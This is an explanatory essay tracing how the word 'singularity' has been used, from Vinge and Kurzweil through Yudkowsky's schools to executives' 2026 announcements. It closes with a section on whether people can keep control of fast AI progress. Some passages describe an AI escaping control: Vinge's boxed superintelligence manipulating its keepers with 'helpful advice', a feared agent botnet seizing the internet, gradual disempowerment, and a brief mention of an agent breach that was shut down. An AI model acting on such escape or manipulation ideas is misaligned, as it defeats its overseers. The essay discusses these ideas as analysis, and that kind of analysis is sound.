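Vinge's most useful sentence for judging later claims follows his discussion of von Neumann: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without superhumanity, he wrote, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took the idea of this glut from the biologist Gunther Stent, who in 1969 had predicted a golden age in which progress would end.

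By this standard, no amount of new technology is a singularity unless it includes greater-than-human intelligence. Cures for every disease, free energy, a robot in every home and fewer critical interventions in Teslas would not qualify. A proof of a famous conjecture comes closer because it is a product of intelligence, but one proof is not enough.

In an interview with the writer Kevin Kelly, excerpted by Elon University, Vinge described his claim as "very narrow". He said that if people ever made machines as smart as themselves, it would be a small step to machines smarter than any human, and "that's it". In his 1993 essay he claimed much more, including that nobody could prevent or control the transition.

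### "Beyond any hope of control"

Vinge used this phrase to describe how the change would look "from the human point of view". He thought Good had understood the runaway but had not faced its most disturbing consequence, that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge argued that over several years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

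Thinking faster than its owners would not be enough to free the machine, since they could refuse to act on its advice. But owners who never acted on it would have little reason to keep the machine. Vinge's argument therefore applies best to owners who want to profit from the machine without checking everything it proposes.

The other way to keep such a machine safe would be to build rules into its mind, like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than versions without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous versions. Similarly, he argued that even if every government feared the Singularity, the economic and military advantages of automation would keep development going.

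This second argument depends on how people compete, which they can change. Vinge partly accepted this. "We are the initiators," he wrote, and he compared people's freedom to choose the starting conditions to a small push that starts an avalanche. He thought people could influence the transition beforehand but not steer it once it was under way.

In comments added to the essay in 2003 and included in a later reprint, Vinge wrote that planning might help in a "soft takeoff", which would last decades or perhaps more than a century. A "hard takeoff" would take only a few hundred hours, he wrote. The worst case he could imagine was an arms race in which two nations surrendered all human judgement in the last few hours of the race.

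Musk said in March 2026 that a hard takeoff was under way. More than 5,000 hours have passed since then, and people still run the companies that build AI. His claim was wrong by Vinge's definition, although he may have meant only that progress was very fast.

### The signs Vinge expected

Vinge also described what people should see as the Singularity approached. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving productive jobs to a shrinking elite, until true technological unemployment arrived. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon become commonplace. He had once found it easy to invent ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 the delay seemed closer to eighteen months. (He allowed that he might just be losing his imagination.)

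Vinge expected other creative people to run into the problem science-fiction writers already had. He had met comic-book writers who worried about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. He also expected the Singularity to loom larger "till the notion becomes a commonplace".

These signs are weak evidence because ordinary progress could produce all of them. Automation can move up to more skilled work for decades without any machine becoming smarter than people. The last sign is especially weak because chief executives announcing the singularity would count towards it even if the word were only in fashion.

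Vinge expected the event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it. He imagined one of them protesting that the previous models had all been "catatonic" and that the team had only been adjusting some parameters. If he was right, even people watching carefully for signs might get little warning.

He was more specific about what people would see if the Singularity never came. Computer hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

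One reason it might turn out this way was that nobody knew how much computing a brain does. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, a minority of participants thought that the largest computers had at least a thousandth of the human brain's computing power. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, in which case the brain might be as much as ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the time.

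In his 2003 comments, Vinge said he had missed the strongest objection, which was that people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organise it into a superhuman mind. He half-seriously proposed a law under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed improvement, so exponential progress in chips would bring only linear progress in what computers could do.

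He recommended watching progress on large software projects and progress in applying biological methods to massively parallel systems. The second was well chosen, because today's AI runs on large artificial neural networks, which were loosely inspired by the brain and do huge numbers of calculations in parallel.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, returned to the idea that people might never manage to "do the software", and called the result "The Age of Failed Dreams". He still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, meaning that he ranked it above other futures in which civilisation survives. He could have held this view while thinking a catastrophe was more likely than the Singularity.

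### What Vinge had changed by 2010

At an AI conference in July 2010, Vinge (2010) kept his range of 2005 to 2030 for the Singularity. He also still thought that what came after it was unknowable. When asked whether people now knew more about that world, he answered "no", because the most intelligent actors would be beyond human understanding. But he thought people might have learned more about the period leading up to the Singularity.

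The list of routes no longer had a separate entry for biology, which Vinge said "doesn't have legs" in this context. He replaced it with "Digital Gaia", a world in which tiny networked sensors and processors are built into nearly everything, including people. He considered the number of possible routes one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity would happen, since no single route had to succeed. This holds only if the routes can fail separately, and several might fail together if nobody could write the necessary software.

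In 1993 Vinge thought the best comparison for the singularity was the rise of humans among the animals, in which one species pulled ahead of the rest. By 2010 he thought a closer one might be the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared within a few million years, around half a billion years ago. This comparison suggests many kinds of mind instead of a single successor, and Vinge asked whether the first to arrive would block the others.

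People fared better in this version. Vinge described humans and their near-term enhancements as early arrivals themselves, who could keep up with the first events and perhaps influence them. He thought later minds might also want to keep ordinary humans as "the all-purpose backup" in case of disaster. He qualified this hope when the host of the 2007 talk asked how long AI might be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them. Vinge answered "About four hours", according to the Long Now Foundation (2007).

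In the 2010 talk, Vinge also reported that many enthusiasts for intelligence amplification thought the Singularity might be as easy to understand and navigate as earlier technological revolutions if people themselves were becoming smarter. Vinge had doubts about the safety of this route, at least if it happened abruptly. But the view implies that whether the Singularity is unknowable depends on the observer, since an enhanced human might understand what an unchanged one could not. Kurzweil built his version of the singularity around that possibility.

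### Kurzweil's curve and date

Vinge and Kurzweil both started from the exponential improvement of computers. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, assumed that it would continue for a few more decades and said the most important result would be intelligence and creativity beyond those of present-day humans. In *The Singularity Is Near*, published the same year, Kurzweil extended the trend past that point and used it to choose a date.

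Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is a generalisation from history, not a law of physics. He argued that in both biological evolution and technology, each stage supplies the tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. For instance, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. Success also attracts more money and talent, and he concluded that the rate of exponential growth itself rises over time.

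He knew that individual technologies reach their limits. In computing, electromechanical switches gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits, and each kept the overall trend going. (Musk's account of breakthroughs as a series of S-curves follows the same pattern.) The argument's weak point is its assumption that a successor will always arrive in time. The four past transitions make a fifth more plausible but don't guarantee it.

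Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years, but counting each at its starting rate gives half that. A more serious problem is that there is no agreed unit for "a year of progress".

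The calculation behind 2045 uses something easier to measure, the amount of computing that money can buy:

| Step | Kurzweil's estimate |
|---|---|
| One human brain | 10¹⁶ calculations per second |
| All human brains, for ten billion people | 10²⁶ |
| What $1,000 buys in the mid-2040s | 10²⁶ |
| What a year's spending of $1 trillion buys | 10³⁵ |
| That year's new computing compared with all human brains | a billion times as much |

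On the same curve, each year's new computers would match the combined capacity of all human brains by the early 2030s. Kurzweil set the singularity later, at the billionfold level, because he thought the earlier level would not expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He described the singularity as a period in which "human life will be irreversibly transformed".

Kurzweil's date is sensitive to both the assumed growth rate and the threshold. He expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of one brain around 2020. Getting from there to the equivalent of all human brains in 25 years takes about 33 doublings, or one every nine months. Doubling every year would move the date to 2053, and doubling every two years would move it to 2086. If Kurzweil had set his threshold at a million times human capacity instead of a billion, doubling every nine months would have given a date around 2037.

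Nothing becomes infinite in 2045, which is only the year in which the curve reaches the level Kurzweil chose.

The calculation also treats computing power as a measure of intelligence. That assumes somebody finds the right software, which Vinge considered the step most likely to fail. Kurzweil answered that brain scanning was improving exponentially too, and that researchers would use it to work out how the brain operates and copy its methods. He expected AI to reach human level by 2029.

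### The merger of people and machines

Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines. Tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect the brain to computers, and the artificial part of each person's thinking would grow until it far exceeded the biological part. He argued that the resulting civilisation would still be human. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarised the promise as transcending biology, uploading brains to computers and achieving "the dreams of the ancient religions", including eternal life.

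Kurzweil restated the forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024). He kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He focused more than before on the individual, whose intelligence would grow millions of times greater through a direct connection to computers.

Vinge and Kurzweil therefore gave the same word nearly opposite roles in forecasting. Vinge used it for the point beyond which forecasts fail, so he gave a range of dates for the Singularity's arrival and said that what came afterwards was unknowable. Kurzweil predicted his singularity by extending a trend that continued smoothly through it, and he used the trend to describe life afterwards. If Vinge was right that old models must be discarded once superhuman minds exist, Kurzweil had no grounds for extending the curve from 2029 to 2045. If the curve does hold across those years,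 at least one old model will have remained useful, contrary to Vinge's claim.

Kurzweil could reply that enhanced people would be making the progress and could understand it. That works only if the enhancement keeps up with the machines. Vinge warned in 1993 that a fast connection to the brain would be hard to make. He wrote that simply inserting a grid of high-speed receivers "certainly won't do it", and suggested that the links might have to be in place while an embryo's brain was still forming. Kurzweil's timetable also puts human-level AI in 2029 but the connection between brains and computers in the 2030s, so for several years, at least, people would have to deal with such machines using the minds they have now.

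## Which meanings does the word carry now?

Vinge and Kurzweil disagreed about whether anyone could forecast past the singularity, but by 2007 people were using the word for both views at once. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute, complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted these ideas into three schools, which also help explain what the heads of technology companies mean when they announce that the singularity has begun.

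### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and people who judge by their own lifetimes expect too little of it | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, including AI, fairly precisely | Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart and perhaps the writer Alvin Toffler |
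| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far, and technology that improves on them will make the future different in kind | Only a mind at least as smart can predict a superhuman one, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop | The loop runs away at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and soon produces superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

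The core claims support one another. If technological change is accelerating, technology that improves on human intelligence will arrive sooner than most people expect. If that technology then helps to design its successor, it adds another cause of acceleration. If the new minds keep extending their lead over human ones, the future will differ from the past in more than its devices. Anyone can accept these claims without naming a date, expecting runaway growth or giving up on prediction.

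The strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, nobody can make such predictions, because they would have to outguess a superhuman mind.

The same forecast also conflicts with the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because Moore's law describes how fast human engineers improved chips. If human engineers double chip performance every eighteen months, AI engineers working a thousand times faster would take about thirteen hours, provided nothing else slowed them down. Factories and experiments would slow them down, but extending the Moore's law curve would still predict the wrong dates unless those delays cancelled the whole speedup.

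The strong event-horizon and intelligence-explosion claims conflict, though Yudkowsky didn't spell this out. To say that a superhuman mind will rapidly improve itself until it becomes a superintelligence is to predict something important about its behaviour. If its behaviour were absolutely unpredictable, we couldn't rule out that it would stop after the first improvement.

Yudkowsky stated the condition for an explosion more carefully than Good had. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom must on average cause more than one other to split. Each improvement in intelligence must likewise lead to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each leads to 0.9 on average, one improvement produces about ten in total, counting itself, and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round of improvements contains about 117. Requiring improvements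 "of similar size" adds the premise missing from Good's argument, that the gains must not shrink too quickly.

He called the event-horizon thesis the original meaning, saying that Vinge coined the word, but in 1958 Ulam had already used "singularity" for accelerating progress.

Yudkowsky also described a "dreaded fourth meaning" that people invent after reading about the singularity third-hand. In this version, some "crazy nerds" believe that something huge and unspecified is about to happen. He complained that it contains no argument.

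### Sandberg's longer list

Two years later, Sandberg included the three schools in his list of nine meanings. These are the other six:

- **Self-improving technology:** better tools make it quicker to develop the next tools, whether or not anyone or anything becomes smarter.
- **Emergence of superintelligence:** smarter-than-human minds come into existence, by whatever route. The Singularity Institute used this definition.
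- **Phase transition:** the world shifts to a new form of organisation, as when single cells combined into multicellular organisms.
- **Complexity disaster:** growing interconnection brings growing rewards but also instability, until a crisis forces a different pattern.
- **Inflexion point:** growth stops speeding up and begins to slow.
- **Infinite progress:** the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity within a finite time.

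Defining the singularity as an inflexion point gives the word almost the opposite of its usual meaning. Sandberg illustrates this definition with logistic growth, in which knowledge X grows at the rate r(K − X)X, where r is a constant and K is the most that anyone could know. If K is 100, the rate is 900r when X is 10, 2,500r when X is 50, and 900r again when X is 90. The singularity would come when knowledge reaches half its maximum, because it grows fastest then.

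Yudkowsky dismissed this meaning as a mere definition from which nothing follows. That seems harsh, because if it were accurate, the most disruptive years would come in the middle, and later generations would live through less change than earlier ones.

Sandberg also noted that people who agree on a meaning can still differ about scale. The singularity might happen to one small group or to the whole economy, and on the timescale of computers or of history. He also found confusion over whether the important thing was a point-like event, its uniqueness, the whole process or the long historical trend.

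### Why researchers moved to other words

Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Singularity Institute, dropped the word from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). The immediate reason was that its brand clashed with that of Singularity University, a private institute founded by Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis (later Musk's podcast host). Singularity University had just acquired the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and the older organisation agreed to change its name as part of the deal.

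Another reason came from its market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also recommended a very general name, because an organisation's work can change. The institute was moving towards technical research at the time. It remained interested in the underlying idea, and kept its mission of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

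Some of its supporters criticised the word more bluntly in the forum thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*. One wrote that the word had "pretty much lost its meaning", and another that it sounded like pseudoscience. A third said that when he mentioned the Singularity Institute in the pub, people who knew the word said "ah, Kurzweil!" A few comments on a friendly forum are weak evidence of what researchers in general thought, but they show why an organisation closer to Good's ideas than to Kurzweil's might want another name.

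The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people had used "singularity" in many different senses and that it had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura, like a prophecy of a coming perfect age. He preferred "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence", which named the possibilities he wanted to discuss.

The narrower words also let Bostrom separate his argument from arguments about growth curves. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. After another jump of similar size, it would double about every two weeks. Bostrom puts little weight on this pattern and says there are stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously, so a reader who rejects the extrapolation still has to answer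 his other arguments.

AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to the risks of AI, describes "singularity" as "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community", the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The site lists several narrower terms, including hard and soft takeoffs, which Vinge also distinguished. A takeoff can be continuous, with no abrupt jumps, and still become very fast.

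With these terms, people can state disagreements that the word "singularity" hides. Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a slow takeoff, in which growth speeds up without a sudden jump. Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvements by human engineers may produce leaps in ability large enough to cause a hard takeoff before AI starts improving itself. Both could say they expect the singularity, but they disagree about its cause, its speed and how much warning people would get.

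Researchers still use the older word, "singularity", as a heading. The online forum LessWrong's entry on it describes Yudkowsky's three schools and explains that on the site the word mostly means the intelligence explosion.

Outside research, the word came back into fashion after ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023, Axios' *The singularity is here, again* reported that Silicon Valley was "obsessing" about the singularity. The believers it described meant an irreversible shift in which AI becomes self-improving and more powerful than humankind. Axios rated the threat as "minimal".

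### Altman's changing use of the word

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used "singularity" in at least two ways since January 2025. That month he posted what he called a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025) reports that he soon said the story was about either the hypothesis that the world is a computer simulation or the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment comes. On the second interpretation, the singularity is an event that people could pass through without noticing, much as an astronaut could cross a black hole's event horizon.

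By June, Altman had decided which side humanity was on, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His main evidence was that researchers were using AI to speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He acknowledged that this differed from an AI system updating its own code fully autonomously, and he thought superintelligence was close but had not arrived.

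Crossing an event horizon happens at a single moment, but elsewhere in the essay Altman described a gradual process. He wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". An exponential curve looks that way from every point, so any reason to think humanity crossed a horizon in the 2020s has to come from AI's new role in research.

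Altman also predicted that AI systems would be able to work out novel insights in 2026 and that robots might be able to do real-world tasks in 2027. The 2026 forecast came true, most clearly in mathematics. He thought living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He also described life after superintelligence, which nobody should be able to forecast if the strong event-horizon claim were true. Despite its imagery, the essay fits best with accelerating change, plus a mild version of the intelligence explosion.

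Altman doesn't say that people have lost control. The first step in his plan for the future was to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term. That step would make little sense if people could no longer direct events.

*Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) placed Altman roughly in the slow-takeoff camp and offered some evidence for his view. The AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team at the Tokyo company Sakana AI built a coding agent that modified its own program, tested the result and stored each working version as a starting point for more changes. After 80 generations, its score on a standard coding test rose from 20% to 50%.

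This was real but limited self-improvement. The agent changed the program around a language model, including how it used tools, but did not train a better model. Its gains carried over when the researchers swapped in a different model, which suggests the agent had found generally useful ways of working.

In July 2026 Altman went further, telling the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and adding, "This is the moment." He also called the change part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point, so he probably didn't mean that a sudden break had just happened.

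Reporters explained the remark in different ways. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the singularity as the point when AI surpasses humans. ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* described it as the point when AI can improve itself, with rapid progress that people may struggle to control. AI could meet either condition without meeting the other.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity, people would lose control of AI, and AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. He argued that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify, because the OpenAI agent was trying to complete a task that people had assigned, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. An article from the University of Sydney objects that AI models don't edit their own weights (the numbers that store what they have learned) as they run, and that people start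 every cycle of improvement.

These objections work against anyone who thinks AI has become independent. They are weaker against Altman, who counted the takeoff as starting when people used AI to improve AI. By that standard, the singularity could begin while people were still choosing the goals and running the training. His claim is easier to defend than the one his critics attacked, but much less dramatic.

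### Hassabis, Clark and Amodei

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind at the time and now chairs it, closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that humanity was "at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor afterwards that he and his colleagues had debated whether to include the line. He said he interpreted the word to mean "the era that we're in".

Taken literally, that definition would make the announcement true in any year, because people always live in their own era. His reasons for the announcement were that AI agents were becoming useful, coding was "starting to work properly", and AI was accelerating parts of science and mathematics. None of this requires a superhuman mind, and he described AGI as still to come and needing to understand the physical world.

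Hassabis's metaphor is also milder than Altman's, since a walker in the foothills can still turn back, unlike anything that crosses an event horizon. He may not have intended the difference, but the image fits a process that has barely started.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a clearer definition in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) described the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so much that people find it hard to keep up. He said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that this had begun.

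Clark quoted Vinge in support, but Vinge's claim was about what happens "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", a condition that Clark's definition doesn't include. Millions of copies of an AI system about as clever as a good scientist might speed up research enough to meet Clark's definition, even if none of them were the superhuman mind Vinge considered essential.

He cited evidence from several fields. People had used AI to propose solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The AI had often supplied core insights. Researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find possible drugs, and AI systems were increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

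The mathematics is the strongest of these, because people had worked on the same problems for years. The amount of code is a weaker measure, since ten times as much code doesn't necessarily contain ten times as many good ideas.

Clark also said that a general speed-up would have to overcome a trend of about half a century, in which the number of researchers has grown rapidly while each has become less productive, apparently because new ideas are getting harder to find. A sustained reversal across many fields would be good evidence for his kind of singularity. But he told his audience to expect science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years". He has evidence that a possible cause of the speed-up exists, but most of the speed-up is still a forecast.

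Falling behind is also different from losing control. Clark's lecture was largely about how people could share the benefits of AI if they used foresight and restraint, which assumes they still have choices to make.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers to talk about "the AI exponential", according to Axios. Axios doesn't report his reasons, so it's unclear whether he shares Bostrom's objections to "singularity". His phrase implies less than "singularity" does, because exponential growth never reaches a mathematical singularity and the phrase implies nothing about superhuman minds or whether people can foresee or control what happens.

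Calling AI progress exponential could even understate it. Axios reports that Anthropic expects its Claude models may soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. If that made each doubling take less time than the last, progress would be faster than exponential.

### The Collisons' singularity

Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, have given the singularity a starting date. In February 2026 Patrick Collison predicted that people would look back on the first quarter of the year as "the first quarter of the Singularity", according to Gizmodo's *What if this was how you found out the singularity has begun*. At Stripe's conference that spring, he and his brother announced that it was day 119 of the singularity.

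They put the date in writing on 19 August, in a letter to investors that they signed with a colleague. They wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity", and that the company had operated on that basis since (Stripe, 2026).

Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes the letter differently, as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity". That sounds like a discovery, whereas "We decided" sounds more like a working assumption, which a company can sensibly adopt without being sure it is true.

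The Collisons distanced themselves from "millenarian forecasts" and said they had simply seen a large inflection in long-run trends. Their example was a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies. Stripe told Kahn that incorporations through its Atlas service had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups to Stripe had risen by 50% in a year. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median 2025 business had at the same stage.

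Kahn also cites evidence from outside the company. A Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of census data found that the number of one-person firms in the United States had risen by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms was roughly flat. The institute attributed the rise to AI agents, which can do jobs that a founder would once have hired someone for.

All this is decent evidence that AI has made it easier to start a business. It is little evidence about machine intelligence, and one sharp rise doesn't show that growth will keep accelerating. Stripe's customers are also unusual because, as the Collisons acknowledged, innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. *The silicon god delusion*, from the Financial Times's Alphaville, objected that the letter discusses the singularity only in terms of company formation, and added that AI's effects on productivity and employment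 across the economy were still barely visible.

"Inflection" can also cause confusion. The Collisons meant that a trend had turned sharply upwards, whereas in Sandberg's list the inflexion point is where growth starts to slow.

The letter also had a commercial purpose. Its main news was that Stripe was buying OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that Stripe presented the singularity as a reason to remain a private company. Saying that the era is hard to predict is a convenient way to ask investors for patience, though that doesn't make the letter's figures wrong.

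By Vinge's standard, a boom in new companies belongs with the "glut of technical riches" he expected if superhuman intelligence never came. Unlike Altman and Hassabis, though, the Collisons picked something people can count.

Their guests at the conference used the word differently. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Friedman, an investor who now works at Meta, called the present "the slow part of the singularity". Models still improve through the work of people, who hold meetings, make mistakes and need sleep. He expected progress to speed up sharply once AI could improve itself. For Friedman, then, the intelligence explosion is a later stage of the singularity.

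Gross, who also works at Meta, was more cautious, saying "we don't really know what a singularity is." He suggested that the first quarter of 2026 might count as the beginning for a different reason: large businesses, worried about safety, had started to limit their use of AI.

Will Gaybrick, a Stripe executive, stretched the term furthest, using it to mean little more than rapid growth. In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote*, he said that "we're seeing the singularity within our products", citing a seven-year-old programming tool whose use had risen after barely changing for a long time.

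### From an event to a period

The table compares these uses with Musk's. "Required" means that the speaker's criterion would fail without it.

| Speaker | Stated or implied criterion | Closest school | Superhuman minds required? | Loss of control required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | A critical moment that people can't identify | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI helps to speed up AI research | Accelerating change, with a mild intelligence explosion | No, but he expected them soon | No |
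| Altman, July 2026 | None stated; part of one exponential | Accelerating change | Not stated | No |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | Useful agents, working code, faster science | Accelerating change | No | No |
| Clark, October 2026 | Science moves so fast that people struggle to keep up | Accelerating change | No | No |
| The Collisons, August 2026 | A sharp upward turn in long-run business trends | Accelerating change | No | No |
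| Amodei | Avoids the word; prefers "the AI exponential" | Accelerating change | No | No |
| Musk, March 2026 | What happens next is hard to predict | Event horizon | Not stated | No |
| Musk, November–December 2026 | Superhuman feats, shorter cycles of self-improvement | Intelligence explosion | Yes | No, but he thinks it may follow |

The word used to mean an event and now mostly means a period. Hassabis calls it an era, Friedman says it has a slow part, and Altman thinks it happens bit by bit. The Collisons give an exact date, but only for its beginning. People still use phrases that suit the older meaning, such as "this is the moment" and "past the event horizon", which is partly why the announcements sound more dramatic than the explanations that follow.

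Kurzweil was already calling the singularity a "period" in 2005, and Vinge allowed for a soft takeoff lasting decades. The condition for entering it has changed more. Vinge's singularity required superhuman intelligence, but most people who now announce the singularity say or imply that it began at an earlier stage, while humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers. Musk is the main exception, because he says superintelligence is already here.

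One can reasonably argue that the singularity starts before superhuman minds exist, since any process that leads to them must begin earlier. The Industrial Revolution had no exact starting date either, but a mill owner in 1800 could have correctly said that it had begun, before the railways arrived.

Historians can date the start of the Industrial Revolution because they know what it led to, whereas someone who announces the start of the singularity today is also predicting how it will continue. If AI progress levelled off in 2028, few people would later regard 2026 as its beginning, even if many companies had opened that year.

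Journalists still tend to explain the word as an event. Axios called it the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, and a few months later, in November 2026, Kahn called it a "turning point". A reader who has learned one of these definitions and then hears an executive say that the singularity is here could easily conclude that AI has overtaken people or escaped their control. Most of the executives in the table were claiming only that progress had become very fast.

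## Can technology advance very fast while people stay in control?

Very fast progress and loss of control could each happen without the other. Computers became billions of times more powerful over fifty years without anyone losing control of them.

People could also lose control of a particular AI system, or of the course of events. The second might happen even if every machine still had a working off switch, because nobody would be willing to accept the consequences of using the switches.

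### Four combinations

| | People stay in control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | AI in mathematics, 2023–2026 | AI agents take over much of the internet (feared) |
| **Slow progress** | Electricity | Gradual disempowerment (hypothesised) |

Mathematics is the clearest recent case of fast progress under human control. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Mathematicians may find this unsettling, but people stay in control because a proof has no effect until somebody checks and uses it.

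Vinge's hard takeoff is the classic example of technology advancing fast while people lose control. Dario Amodei gave a more specific one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period doesn't begin until March 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right.

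Electricity spread slowly, and people had decades to write safety codes and rebuild factories around it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use electricity as a model for AI. They accept that AI may transform society as much as electricity did, but reject treating AI like a separate species.

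AI forecasters can call a takeoff "slow" because people would see it coming, even if the economy grows much faster than it does today. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Paul Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, thinks the economy will double within four years before it ever doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, nearly seven times the present rate.

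### Losing control without an explosion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation through a series of small improvements in AI, without a sudden leap in ability or an AI that plots against anyone.

They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that they all depend on human work. Coffee is available because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and customers can afford it because they are paid for their own work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century.

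If AI did most of this work more cheaply, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Governments could also have less reason to serve their citizens. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would need its citizens much less.

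Culture has had its own safeguard, because an ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them or lose to less harmful ones. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

Each of these changes would make the others harder to resist. A company that replaced its staff with AI would grow richer, and could spend some of that money lobbying for rules that favoured further replacement. A rival that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business. Nobody would have to choose the final outcome, and each step towards it might look sensible.

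The early signs could be encouraging. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. They also describe a milder outcome in which people are richer than today but have less and less say. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them.

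The argument's most doubtful step is that people wouldn't use their power while they still had it. Voters could tax AI companies and share the proceeds, or reserve certain decisions for humans, long before governments stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to resist, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. These obstacles mean voters could fail, but they don't show that failure is likely.

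The scenario also requires AI to eventually become very capable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI levelled off before it could replace most human work, people would still be needed and would keep the influence that being needed gives them. But the process could take five years or fifty, so slow progress doesn't guarantee that people stay in control.

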